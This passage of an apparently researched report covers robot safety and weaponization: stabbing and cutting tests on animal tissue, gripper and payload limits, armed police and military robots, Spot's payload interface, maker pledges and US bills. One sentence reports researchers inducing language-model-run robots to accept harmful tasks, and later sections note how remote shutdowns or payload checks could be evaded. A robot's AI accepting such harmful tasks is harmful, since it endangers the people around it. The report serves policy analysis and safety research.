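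The team then tried the tools on a pig's leg. Robotiq's *Are you still doubting collaborative robots safety*, a gripper maker's blog post about the DLR video, gives the stabbing speed as 0.64 metres per second. With detection off, some of the wounds could have killed a person, according to the news report *Researchers study knife-wielding robots (w/ Video)* (2010). With detection on, the stab wounds were shallower. In slicing movements, the kitchen knife and scalpel cut deep with detection off and did not penetrate with it on. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports that Haddadin, who led the study, finally offered his own arm as a target with the safety system running.

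This success was possible because a stab takes longer than a collision. In the crash tests, even instant detection could not soften a hard blow to the head, which is over in about 10 milliseconds. A knife moving at 0.64 metres per second needs about 55 milliseconds to sink 35 mm into something soft. Every 10 milliseconds the robot takes to react and stop can add as much as 6.4 mm of depth. Whether a few millimetres matter depends on where the blade enters and what lies underneath.

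Collision detection works only if the robot has no reason to cut. A robot that slices a joint of pork has to keep pushing when the blade meets flesh, so its detection threshold must be higher than the force of cutting. Its joint sensors can't distinguish the pork from the hand steadying it, so it would need cameras or some other sensor to do that. Collision detection is also a setting, and somebody who wants the robot to stab a person could turn it off, so the results with detection off are the relevant ones for deliberate attacks.

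### Corners and edges

DLR's tools were ordinary household and workshop objects, so it is hard to derive general limits from them. A Munich group that includes Haddadin has since used three standard shapes: a 90-degree wedge, a pointed corner and a sheet about 1.5 mm thick. All three are aluminium with unrounded edges, but they are far less sharp than a knife.

Kirschner and colleagues first simulated trapped hands by dropping the shapes, with masses of 0.5 to 8 kg behind them, onto pigs' dew claws and chicken drumsticks at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Dew claws are the small toes at the back of a pig's foot and resemble human fingers. They ran 351 tests on claws and 117 on drumsticks, with only three repeats for each combination of mass and speed.

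In the tests that cut pig skin, the peak force averaged 496 newtons for the corner, 860 for the sheet and 1,279 for the wedge, with a wide spread around each average. Chicken skin split at much lower forces, averaging between 78 and 94 newtons. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 mm thick, while pig skin ranges from 1 to 6 mm and chicken skin is at most about 1.5 mm. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it, so the pig figures could make a corner look safer than it is. Because the forces for pig and chicken skin differ by a factor of 6 to 14, the tests don't establish how much force a human hand can take.

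The team tested whether a robot could work safely with such objects by having an arm push a screwdriver and an electronics board into claws held against a wooden wall. They chose poses that kept the effective mass below 2 kg and limited the speed to 0.1 metres per second for the screwdriver and 0.2 for the board. The screwdriver hit bone 16 times and the board 13 times, leaving some dents in the skin but no cuts. At those speeds the arm carried less than 0.04 joules of kinetic energy, under a tenth of what the flesh of the hand stores at ISO's limit for a blunt blow.

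A hand can tolerate more impact when it is able to recoil. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) mounted the shapes on one pendulum and pigs' feet on another, then swung the first into the second 720 times. The first pendulum had an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg, which covers typical lightweight robot arms. The table shows how often the skin was cut when the pendulum holding the pigs' feet had an effective mass of 6.4 kg, representing a whole human arm.

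| Shape | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Speeds up to 1 m/s | Speeds up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| Corner | 63% | 32% | 17% |
| Sheet | 40% | 6% | 0% |

None of the impacts below 1 metre per second damaged tendon or bone. Slowing down helps, but the ISO force limit allows a blunt arm with an effective mass of 6 kg to strike a free hand at 1.38 metres per second. At that speed, a corner would often draw blood.

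The two papers from 2024 describe the same data on trapped hands differently. The first concludes that speeds below 0.5 metres per second seem feasible without causing open wounds. The second notes that speeds of 0.25 metres per second and above easily cut the skin, and that the harmless impacts mostly involved masses below 4 kg. The second, stricter reading is the better basis for a speed limit because the pig skin was so tough.

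Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, added 1,080 glancing blows and converted the group's results into energy limits. With the heavier arm, the skin stayed intact up to 0.78 joules for the corner, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. Glancing blows needed more than twice as much energy as direct hits to cause injury. By that ratio, a corner that hits a free hand directly could break the skin with less than 0.4 joules. The blunt force limit allows a 6 kg arm to carry 5.8 joules into the same collision, about fifteen times as much. Even the 1-joule cap that Califano and colleagues enforced on their robot arm would not rule out a cut.

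These limits are probably still too high. In the new tests, the corner cut the skin in a few cases even at the lowest masses and speeds, so the team wants further trials with less energy. The researchers also expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin. A scalpel would need far less energy to cut skin than an aluminium corner does.

### Grippers and the tools they can hold

Any gripper that can hold kitchen or workshop tools can therefore hold something that injures people at forces and speeds permitted for a blunt arm. Designers can respond in several ways, but each makes the robot less useful.

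The simplest way to keep a robot from holding a dangerous object is to leave off the gripper. A robot that patrols a warehouse or reads gauges hardly needs one, but a household robot couldn't do most of its work without one. Somebody could still attach a blade to the robot's body, and preventing that depends on what mounts the body has.

Knives are light, so a grip too weak to hold one would also be too weak for many useful objects. If the friction coefficient between the fingers and the object is 0.4, a two-fingered gripper needs to squeeze with about 2.5 newtons to hold a 200-gram knife and just over 12 newtons to hold a full one-litre bottle. Sprout's software cap of 12 newtons would therefore allow the knife but let the bottle slip. A weak grip does limit how hard the robot can push with the knife, because the handle starts to slide through the fingers. At 12 newtons of grip, the handle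 slides when the push reaches about 10 newtons, which is still five times what ISO's pressure limit would allow on a point of 1 mm². A handle that rests against the palm might not slide at all.

Limiting how far a gripper can close has a similar problem. A gripper whose fingers always stay at least 5 cm apart could carry boxes and would drop a knife, but it would also drop a spoon, a sock or the handle of a saucepan. A suction cup also holds only some objects. Either would suit a parcel depot, where the robot handles one kind of object all day, but would be of little use in a kitchen. These limits are built into the gripper, but grippers are often easy to swap because makers design arms to take different ones.

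The next option is to let the robot hold sharp tools but train it to recognise them, so that it can refuse some tasks or take more care. A camera will easily spot a chef's knife on a clean counter, but it may miss one under a tea towel, or a chip in the rim of a glass. If the system misses 1% of sharp objects and the robot handles 50 a day, it will carry one without extra care about once every two days. That might be acceptable if people are seldom within reach. Recognition protects against misuse only as reliably as the software that acts on it.

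Once the robot has identified what it is holding, it can slow down to a safe speed. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes a program that computes this speed from the arm's reflected inertia, its velocity and the shape of whatever part might hit someone. This is much better than using one speed for every tool, because a robot carrying a sponge doesn't need to move slowly. But the calculation depends on the shape, so if the robot misidentifies the object, the speed will also be wrong.

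A 60 cm reach takes 0.6 seconds at 1 metre per second and 6 seconds at the 0.1 metres per second of the screwdriver test. Putting away 30 pieces of cutlery, with one reach there and one back for each, would take six minutes instead of 36 seconds. An owner who watches this every evening will be tempted to raise the limit. A low speed also does not protect against a slow push, as the silicone test showed, so the robot needs collision detection too.

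Designers could also keep the blade out of the robot's hand. To chop vegetables, the robot could load them into a food processor that runs only with its lid closed, then press a button. For routine cooking this looks like the best answer, because it protects people without slowing the arm. It would not prevent the robot from picking up a knife left on the counter.

### Harm that needs hardly any force

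Some of the worst things a robot could do involve no collision. A litre of water at 90°C gives up about 230,000 joules as it cools to skin temperature, more than 100,000 times the 1.6 joules that the chest stores at ISO's limit for a blow. Much of that heat would miss a person or run off with the water, but enough could remain to cause a severe burn. Lifting the water takes about 10 newtons, less than any force limit for the human body in the standard, and tipping it out takes less. An energy budget would not prevent this either, because it covers the motion of the arm and not the heat in the water. Nor would either kind of limit stop a robot from mixing bleach and ammonia, the example from Sinha and colleagues.

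A robot can also hurt people by blocking their way. If a 60 kg humanoid collapsed in a doorway during a fire, dragging it clear would take about 290 newtons, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5, and a frail person might not manage it. Sprout would take about 110 newtons. A wheeled robot with its brakes on would be similarly hard to move. Brakes that engage when the power fails protect people in most accidents, but here they would hold the robot in place. Low mass helps, as it does in a fall, and so does a brake release that a bystander can find and use.

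A payload limit helps with hazards such as heat and poisons only when the hazardous object is heavy, and most household hazards are light. Securing the hazard may be more effective than weakening the robot. A locked cupboard or a child-resistant cap stops any robot that lacks the key or the dexterity to open it, whoever is giving the orders. This protection will weaken as robot hands improve, because a robot that can open a medicine bottle for an arthritic owner can open it for anyone.

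Software that refuses dangerous requests would cover more of these cases, but researchers have induced robots run by language models to accept harmful tasks.

### The Dallas police robot

Police made the best-known delivery of this kind deliberately, in Dallas, Texas, in July 2016. A gunman had ambushed officers, killed five of them and barricaded himself in. After negotiations failed, police put an explosive device on the arm of a bomb squad's robot, moved the robot to where he was and set off the device, killing him. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024), an analysis of a bill on armed robots, quotes the Dallas police chief's justification: "Other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger."

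None of the limits on force, speed or energy would have prevented this, because the arm only had to carry the device and hold it in place. The explosive supplied the energy. The police also did not need to defeat any protection. A bomb-disposal robot is built to carry equipment to dangerous objects so that people don't have to, and this job was mechanically very similar. A payload limit low enough to prevent it would probably also have stopped the robot from lifting suspicious packages.

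Dallas changed the argument over what police may do with robots they already own. In late 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in some circumstances, then reversed the decision within days after a public outcry. The city's police chief had said that the force hoped never to do so but needed the option when lives were in imminent danger. Critics quoted by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety replied that police tend to extend powers granted for the most extreme cases to many others. Both sides were arguing about whether police should be allowed to use robots this way, since the hardware was plainly capable of it.

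As it stood in June 2024, the California bill sponsored by Boston Dynamics would have banned making, modifying, selling or operating a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon", with a fine of $1,000 to $5,000. Police could still have used such robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody's life was in imminent danger. The bill would not have let them use one to kill a suspect, as Dallas police did.

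The bill defined a weapon as a device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure people. An explosive device clearly fits that definition. A kitchen knife is designed to cut food, so a robot holding one might well fall outside the ban, and a robot carrying a jug of scalding water almost certainly would.

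## Weapon mounts and general payload interfaces

Force limits cannot stop a robot from carrying a dangerous object, but designers can control how easily one can be attached to the robot's body. On many working robots it is easy, because customers want to add cameras, sensors and arms, and the fittings for these can also hold other objects, including weapons.

### What Spot's interface provides

Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a well-documented payload interface. Its main market is industrial inspection, where customers may want different sensors, such as thermal cameras or gas detectors. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Developer Guide* therefore defines a payload as any device attached to the robot, and allows two payloads plus an arm.

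Rails on Spot's back hold equipment in place. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, two ports supply up to 150 watts each, and a fast Ethernet connection carries data, which the robot can relay to the operator over Wi-Fi. The recommended maximum load is 20.43 kg, about 60% of the robot's weight. iFixit's *Boston Dynamics Spot* lists an older limit of 14 kg, so the capacity has grown by nearly half.

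Tightening the limits on payload weight, power or data would exclude useful equipment before it excluded weapons. One of Boston Dynamics' own add-ons, a computer with a laser scanner, weighs 3.11 kg, about as much as many rifles. Reducing the robot's power supply or data rate would hamper scanners and computers, but a weapon need not use either. A proprietary fitting would slow down amateurs trying to mount weapons, but it would also shut out universities and small firms that build their own sensors, unless Boston Dynamics published the design.

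Spot's software can't easily determine what a payload is for. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Software Interface* explains that the robot needs a payload's mass, centre of mass and moments of inertia to walk properly. A camera housing and a gun with the same weight distribution would have the same values. A registered payload also has a name and description, both written by its developer. But a payload doesn't have to register. At the simplest of the three integration levels in the developer guide, an inert object sits on the robot's back without connecting to its ports or network.

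### Sealed bodies, banned weapons and armed platforms

Makers have three main choices. They can seal the body, offer a general interface and ban weapons by contract, or sell the robot as a platform that may carry weapons.

A sealed body has no rails or exposed ports, which suits a robot that does one job, such as delivering meals in a hospital. It offers no power, data or ready-made mounting for a weapon, so somebody who wanted to arm the robot would probably have to alter the body first. That is an obstacle to casual misuse, but a modest one to anybody with a workshop, and it makes little difference if the robot has hands. Sealing an inspection robot would remove much of its value, because the maker would need a separate model for every combination of sensors. A company could instead sell sealed robots to the public and keep the open version for customers it has vetted. Hobbyists and small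 laboratories would lose access to the open version, but the company would have fewer open robots to keep track of.

Boston Dynamics gives its Spot robot a general payload interface, but its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibits using the robot as a weapon, to hurt or frighten people or animals, or "to enable any weapon". A buyer who breaks this ban voids the warranty and immediately loses the licence to use Spot's software, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The buyer must also cover claims by people the robot injures. The contract normally rules out claims for indirect losses, such as lost sales, but that protection doesn't apply to a buyer who breaks the weapons ban. These terms could deter a business with assets to lose, but would do little to deter somebody planning to shoot people, who already faces a long prison sentence.

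Ghost Robotics has taken the third course with its four-legged Vision 60. In 2021, Ghost and SWORD Defense Systems showed a Ghost robot with a SWORD-made rifle on top. Ghost said that it doesn't make the payloads and is "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots", as quoted from TechCrunch in Seitz's *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun*. It added that it sold only to the US and allied governments and did not ship to Russia or China, despite many inquiries from both.

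SWORD's president, Jeremy Elrod, gave a different reason, telling Carpenter (2023) in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* that armed robots were the future and the United States needed to start discussing them. He said the armed robot was for sale only to military customers and was "many, many years" from reaching police, if it ever did.

Ghost reasonably argues that governments already decide how to use guns, and that a supplier is badly placed to overrule an elected government. The argument depends on the robots staying with those governments. The US military passes surplus equipment to local police, and the agency in charge told Carpenter that it first strips any weapons systems from robots, though this may leave the fittings that held them.

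Spot and the Vision 60 are more similar as machines than their makers' policies suggest. Carpenter's comparison of police and military robots lists neither as coming with weapons. The differences that matter for misuse are who may buy the robot and what the seller allows, and this is also true of bomb-disposal robots. Police departments buy few if any of those with weapons on them, but San Francisco's police said in 2022 that they had 12 working robots they could fit with explosives in an emergency.

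### The open letter of October 2022

By 2022 people were posting videos of powerful guns on four-legged robots, some with details of how they had mounted them. On 6 October that year, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter in response. Crowe (2022) reprints the letter in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* and notes that some of the robots in the videos came from these companies.

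The signatories pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them, and not to support others who do. They promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They also said their own commitment wasn't enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

The pledge's signatories wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Read literally, this means they decline to criticise weapons that governments already have, but don't reserve a right to arm their own robots for an army. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety read it more broadly, as an exception to the pledge for military uses. Boston Dynamics' sale terms contain no military exception to the weapons ban. The company does sell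 to police and military customers, and it lists the inspection of suspicious packages and unexploded ordnance among Spot's uses.

Seitz's sceptical headline was that a company making a robot dog you can put a gun on was telling people not to put a gun on it. The letter set no deadline for the technical features and no penalty for a signatory that broke its pledge. It mainly restricted what the companies themselves would do, although the people in the videos were mostly customers, and people have since armed Unitree's robots. Open Robotics was especially poorly placed to police its users, because its main product, the Robot Operating System, is free software whose licences let anyone use it for any purpose.

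Boston Dynamics defends the pledge by arguing that robots keep people out of mines, contaminated sites and burning buildings, and that the public will not accept robots it associates with guns. The company therefore has a commercial as well as an ethical reason to keep the pledge, which arguably makes it more credible. It has also acted on the pledge at some cost. Michael Perry, then its vice president of business development, said in 2021 that he had turned down a lucrative sale to a haunted house that wanted robots to frighten visitors.

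Customer review of that kind works best for expensive robots. A buyer spending $75,000 on a Spot will usually first talk to a salesperson, who can ask what the robot is for. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, and a company selling thousands of robots at that price, partly through resellers, doesn't have the time or margin to question every buyer.

### Features that could enforce a ban

The letter didn't specify any technical features. Boston Dynamics' specification, developer guide and software documentation for Spot don't describe any feature that would recognise or refuse a weapon. They do describe mechanisms that a company could use to build one, which makes it possible to judge how well such a feature might work.

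Payload authentication is the closest to existing practice. When a self-registering Spot payload powers on, it sends the robot an identifier and a secret, which work like a username and password. Once an administrator accepts the payload in the robot's control panel, it can obtain limited access to the robot's services for 12 hours at a time. This is good protection against a stranger plugging in a device, but it doesn't protect against the owner at all, because the owner appoints the administrator.

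Boston Dynamics could instead require its own digital signature on every payload, as some printer makers do with ink cartridges. The company would then have to inspect each customer's equipment, and it would gain control over who could compete with its own accessories. The requirement would also affect only payloads that connect to the robot electronically. To block the others, Spot would have to detect unexplained weight on its back and stop walking. That might be feasible, since the extra load should change the forces in its legs, but a forgotten toolbox could also stop the robot.

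A robot could also detect a weapon when somebody fires it. A gunshot is loud and jolts whatever holds the gun, so microphones and motion sensors might recognise it, but only after the first shot. The sensors would also have to distinguish a shot from everything else that jolts a walking robot, and Boston Dynamics warns customers that Spot may fall from time to time. If the robot stopped whenever it detected a shot, frequent false alarms would leave it stranded on staircases or in tunnels. A more cautious design could record the event and notify the maker without stopping the robot, though this would do more to help investigators than to protect victims.

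Remote deactivation would work against any type of weapon, because the maker could act on a news report or a call from the police. The robot would have to be online, or stop by itself if it hasn't contacted the maker for some time. Customers who work underground would dislike such a timer, and emergency services would worry about a robot stopping in the middle of a rescue. An intruder might also learn to use the maker's switch on every robot at once.

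### Spot with a paintball gun

An art stunt in 2021 tested both the contract and the maker's ability to control the robot remotely. MSCHF, a Brooklyn collective, bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on its back and invited the public to drive it around a gallery over the internet. According to Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, the website would hand control to a randomly chosen visitor every two minutes for a few hours on 24 February. MSCHF wanted people to think about where such robots were heading, given that Boston Dynamics' earlier work had military funding and its videos now showed robots dancing.

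Boston Dynamics knew about the plan in advance. When MSCHF first approached the company some months earlier, Perry had suggested a gallery event in which robots painted with their arms. MSCHF went quiet, then came back with the paintball idea. According to The Art Newspaper, MSCHF claimed that Boston Dynamics had offered it two free robots if it removed the gun.

Perry said he was concerned that a gun fell outside what the company wanted people to do with Spot, but that it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms of service. The plan was to shoot at art, not people, and a paintball gun is arguably sports equipment. The current ban on using Spot to enable any weapon would give the company a better case, but a lawyer could still argue over what counts as a weapon.

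MSCHF believed that every Spot had a hidden override, but Perry denied that Boston Dynamics could "flip a switch". He said that if the company learned of illegal or harmful use, it could revoke the licence tied to a robot's serial number, which would stop the robot connecting to the company's server for periodic firmware updates. He said the robot would then no longer be active but didn't explain when or how it would stop. If the effect depends on contact with the server, a robot kept offline might go on working. Under the 2025 terms, Boston Dynamics may disable a misused robot's functions, but the clause doesn't describe a method.

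The event went ahead, and The Conversation reports that it ended with Spot malfunctioning. The malfunction isn't good evidence of a remote shutdown, given Perry's account and how often robots break down.

Enforcement would have had drawbacks in any case. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* observed that the company's public condemnation had helped promote the stunt. Matt Rayfield, a programmer at MSCHF, said a shutdown would only bring a second wave of press. Disabling a robot that a customer has bought also shows every other customer that the company can disable theirs.

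Few cases would be easier for a maker to handle, because the owner had announced what it would do, when and where, and didn't intend to hurt anyone. Boston Dynamics still did not prevent it. Someone planning an attack would give no notice, and the attack could be over before the company heard about it.

### The bills that Boston Dynamics supported

Boston Dynamics told lawmakers that pledges weren't enough, then backed bills in two states. According to The Robot Report, it helped develop the Massachusetts bill and was the official sponsor of the California one. After the California bill failed, a weaker one followed in that state.

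| | Massachusetts S.1208 | California AB 2681 (final version) | California SB 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned acts with an armed robot | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing, operating | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, operating | Operating |
| Penalty for a first offence | 18 months to 5 years in custody | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Fine of $100 to $2,000 |
| Research on preventing weaponization | Allowed with a waiver from the attorney general | Allowed | Allowed only if academic or for government use |
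| Outcome | In a Senate committee on 30 June 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Failed in February 2026 |

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), or S.1208, defines a robotic device as one that can move and that operates at a distance from its controller or supervisor, which includes drones. It defines a weapon much as the Californian bill does, as something designed to threaten or injure people, so it probably doesn't cover a robot with a kitchen knife either. Lowering the Bar, a legal humour blog, found an earlier version too broad and joked that under it a robot couldn't have anything "designed to be scary".

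S.1208 also bans using a robot, whether or not it is armed, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain them. This is the part of the bill most relevant to force limits, because it would cover using a strong, unarmed humanoid to hold somebody against a wall. The ban makes no explicit exception for care robots, so a court might have to decide whether holding a confused patient steady counts as restraint.

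The weapons ban exempts the Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working under a Pentagon contract or a waiver. The attorney general could also grant waivers for education and entertainment, which MSCHF might have sought. Waivers would also be available for testing technology that detects, prevents or mitigates unauthorised weaponization, because a company can't easily check whether its robot detects a mounted gun without mounting one. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that supports the bill, says these research waivers would be granted case by case.

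This bill would give police the same two exceptions as the Californian one, for disposing of explosives and for destroying property in an emergency. Carpenter reports that police in Maine have twice used a robot to destroy property when clearing a path to a suspect. The bill would also let police train for permitted uses, but its cross-reference covers training for property destruction and omits bomb disposal, the most common use, apparently because of a numbering mistake.

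Boston Dynamics, the non-profit MassRobotics and a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles testified for S.1208 in July 2025. In *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*, Wessling (2025) quotes Boston Dynamics' lawyer Kelly Peterson, who cited people mounting machine guns on robot dogs and selling robots with flamethrowers. S.1208 lists flamethrowers as weapons, but the House's later redraft, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), does not. The redraft's list only gives examples, so flamethrowers could still count, but a seller could more easily argue that the product is for burning weeds.

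The redraft, H.5444, also adds a minimum of 18 months in custody without parole and limits the bill's warrant and reporting rules to armed police robots. It passed the House 155 to 1 and went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. S.1208 had been in that committee since September 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's bill history.

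Neither version appears to have become law. The usual deadline for formal sessions was 31 July 2026, but new rules allow later sessions for bills in conference committees, where the two chambers reconcile their versions (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). No US laws protected people from armed police drones and robots as of 30 November, according to *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

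California's AB 2681 got further, but the Senate committee that examined it in June 2024 questioned several details. The exemption for defence companies covered only those with existing Pentagon contracts, which could keep newcomers out. The ban might also have covered *BattleBots*, a contest in which remote-controlled machines fight with blades and flamethrowers. The maximum fine of $5,000 would have come to about $20,500 with state surcharges, for an offence that carries no right to a lawyer or a jury.

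The committee also found the research exemption ambiguous. It could have been read as covering either the development of robots that stop other armed robots or the testing of a robot model so that its users can't arm it, and only the second would lead to safer hardware.

Lawmakers then lowered the fines and, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681*, added exemptions for supervised robot competitions without firearms, academic research and film props. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2024. ACLU California Action (2024) criticised the veto, pointing out that no one in either chamber had voted against the bill. In *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported the aim but objected that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to deliver "less-lethal force", for example to drive an armed suspect out of a building. S.1208 is open to the same objection because it counts chemical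 irritants as weapons and has similarly narrow exceptions for police.

The California Legislature's *Weapons* (SB 93, 2025) met Newsom's objection by exempting government employees acting within their jobs. It still failed, although it would have banned only operating an armed robot, not building or selling one.

The best argument for such laws is that they could let police act before an attack. California already punishes possession of machine guns and explosives, but a hobbyist who mounts a lawfully owned rifle on a robot may not be breaking any specific law until something goes wrong. A ban would also help discourage people who arm robots for online attention, which is one of the reasons the California bill's author gave for it.

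Neither S.1208 nor AB 2681 would require companies to build robots differently, for example by adding payload authentication, gunshot detection or a remote switch-off. Their weapons bans apply only to robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon", and S.1208's other rules govern what people do with robots. An unarmed Spot, with its rails, ports and 20 kg payload capacity, would remain legal to make and sell.

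It is defensible for a law to leave out design requirements while no such feature has a record of working, since a badly chosen requirement could disable useful robots and barely hinder an attacker. But a law without design rules gives makers little reason to develop these features. Lawmakers could start with a smaller requirement, such as having makers report which features they have tested and why they did or didn't adopt them.

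## What happened when civilian robots and drones were armed

Since 2022, armies, companies and at least one college have put guns, rocket launchers or flamethrowers on four-legged robots sold for civilian use. The documented cases are demonstrations, exercises and one retail product, not combat. Both sides in Ukraine have used small camera drones to kill people since 2022, so most of the evidence on what happens when somebody arms a civilian machine comes from these drones.

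The table lists the main cases in which somebody armed a four-legged robot whose maker sells it for civilian work.

| Date | Robot | Who armed it | Setting | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Apparently a Unitree Go1 | Apparently a company in St Petersburg | Arms fair in Moscow | Its products are for civilians; it could not trace this one |
| September 2023 | Unitree Go1 | US Marines and Navy researchers | Test on a firing range | Only general statements about civilian use |
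| May 2024 | Unitree B1 | Chinese army | Exercise with Cambodia | It has no dealings with the military |
| April 2025 | Unitree Go2 | Chinese army | Training video | No answer to questions |
| July 2025 | Two Unitree robots | A college in Chongqing and a military training team | Demonstration on a sports field | No answer to questions |
| September 2026 | Probably an AgiBot D1 Max Pro | Serbian army | Live-fire exercise | No known comment |

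### Unitree's robots in three armies' hands

In the first case, in August 2022, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti filmed a robot dog with a rocket launcher at Army-2022, a trade fair sponsored by Russia's defence ministry. The robot wore a black cover, but people on social media soon pointed out that it looked much like Unitree's Go1. Unitree's co-founder Chen Li responded that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military uses (*Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, South China Morning Post, 2022). Unitree could not establish where the robot had come from, and blamed resellers.

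Thirteen months later, US Marines armed what looks like the same model. According to a photo caption by Marty (2023), in *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat*, they tested it on 9 September 2023 at Twentynine Palms, California, as a proof of concept with scientists from the Office of Naval Research. VICE's *US Marines Strapped a Rocket Launcher to a Robot Dog* identifies the robot as a Go1, which anyone could then buy on Amazon for about $5,000. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* describes it as similar or identical to a robot that had appeared in Russia with a rocket launcher and with a submachine gun. OODA Loop's *U.S. Marines Test Robot Dog Armed With A Rocket Launcher* reports that a St Petersburg company had offered the rocket-armed version to the Russian military.

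The Marines were testing an idea and had no plan to issue this robot. One of them says in the official video that it is "not a mil spec platform". The robot was sitting still and braced when the weapon fired. Lt. Aaron Safadi explained in Air Force Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023) that such a robot would let a Marine stay behind cover while the weapon moved closer to its target.

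In May 2024, the Chinese army demonstrated robot dogs, one of them armed, at its annual Golden Dragon exercise with Cambodia. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* describes two robots, one of about 15 kg for scouting and one of about 50 kg that could also strike targets. State television showed the armed robot leading an infantry team and firing a rifle mounted on its back. Unitree's name was visible on it, according to the NZ Herald. Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks, identifies the model as Unitree's B1, and Martina describes it as a modified B1.

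The 2025 cases involve smaller machines. In April, China's military released a video of a robot with a rifle on its back hitting a target, and a close-up shows the Go2 logo. In July, a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of two armed Unitree robots, one with a rifle and one that launched a rocket across an athletic field. Students and teachers developed the demonstration with a military training team, according to state media quoted by Kharon. The military team presumably supplied the weapons and some of the expertise, but this is still the case in the table closest to amateurs arming a robot.

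The table omits the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower on it, because the finished product is openly for sale. In a May 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, lists it among the Unitree robots that American firms resell. During the 2022 lockdown in Shanghai, a housing community strapped a megaphone to a Unitree robot's back to shout orders at residents. Neither the flamethrower nor the megaphone needed a mount designed for it by Unitree.

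### How far Unitree's denials go

After the exercise in Cambodia, Unitree said that it made its products for civilian use and had no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties". No outsider has shown how the army got the robot. The denial may well be accurate, because an army can obtain a robot through a reseller or a university without dealing with the manufacturer. This may not be difficult, since the robot is cheap and widely sold.

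Kharon's procurement records make the university route plausible. Nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over five years, and Kharon found that at least eight of the company's university customers hold licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. North University of China, which does weapons research for the army, said a December 2022 purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Two months earlier, Unitree had signed the open letter against weaponizing robots, in which it promised to review customers' intended uses when possible.

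That phrase may sound worse than it is, because the House committee cites the same purchase under the title of a project to build up ordnance science as an academic discipline. The robot could therefore have gone to a teaching laboratory. Kharon has not traced any university's robot to an army exercise. Still, a seller reviewing its customers would have had good reason to question this one.

Unitree's silence since then is hard to interpret, because it would probably stay quiet whether or not it was selling to the army. It did not answer Kharon's questions in 2025 or Reuters's in 2026. China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what anyone may publish about the military, and Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more, it could not legally disclose it.

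### The Pentagon's list and the import ban

The House committee wrote in its letter that Chinese robot makers, such as Unitree, directly supported China's military, a firmer conclusion than the evidence on sales justifies. It asked the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to investigate. But the committee's "most urgent" worry was remote access. Researchers had reported an undocumented connection through which outsiders might watch a robot's video or log in to it, and the committee was concerned about prisons and military sites that used the robots.

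The Pentagon listed Unitree in June 2026, after a brief earlier listing that Kharon had reported that same year. The Pentagon called the company a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Martina notes that the listing is not a sanction, but it does limit the US military's future use of Unitree's technology. The FCC's July 2026 import ban is broader because it covers future models from every foreign maker. Most of the experts Reuters interviewed supported the ban, mainly as industrial policy, but thought it was too little to help American firms catch up.

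These measures would have prevented few if any of the cases above. Russia, China and Serbia do not buy robots through the United States, and the ban does not cover existing models such as the Go1. The measures also do not affect American robots with the same fittings. The listing might stop the Marines from repeating their test with a Unitree robot, but they could use another company's. The US Army had obtained a waiver in September 2023 to buy two Unitree robots, on the grounds that American firms did not make enough of "a satisfactory quality".

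### Serbia's robot dogs

On 13 September 2026, the Serbian army showed four-legged robots firing automatic weapons and entering a mock building alongside soldiers. Chapple calls them Chinese-designed in *Serbia Reveals Armed Robot Dogs Days After Chinese Humanoid Factory Opening*. The robots took part in a live-fire exercise called Victor 2026, which involved the army, air force, special forces and military police on the Pešter plateau, according to the Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Joint Tactical Live-Fire Exercise “Victor 2026”* (2026). This is a case of repurposing only if the robots were originally civilian models, which has to be established first.

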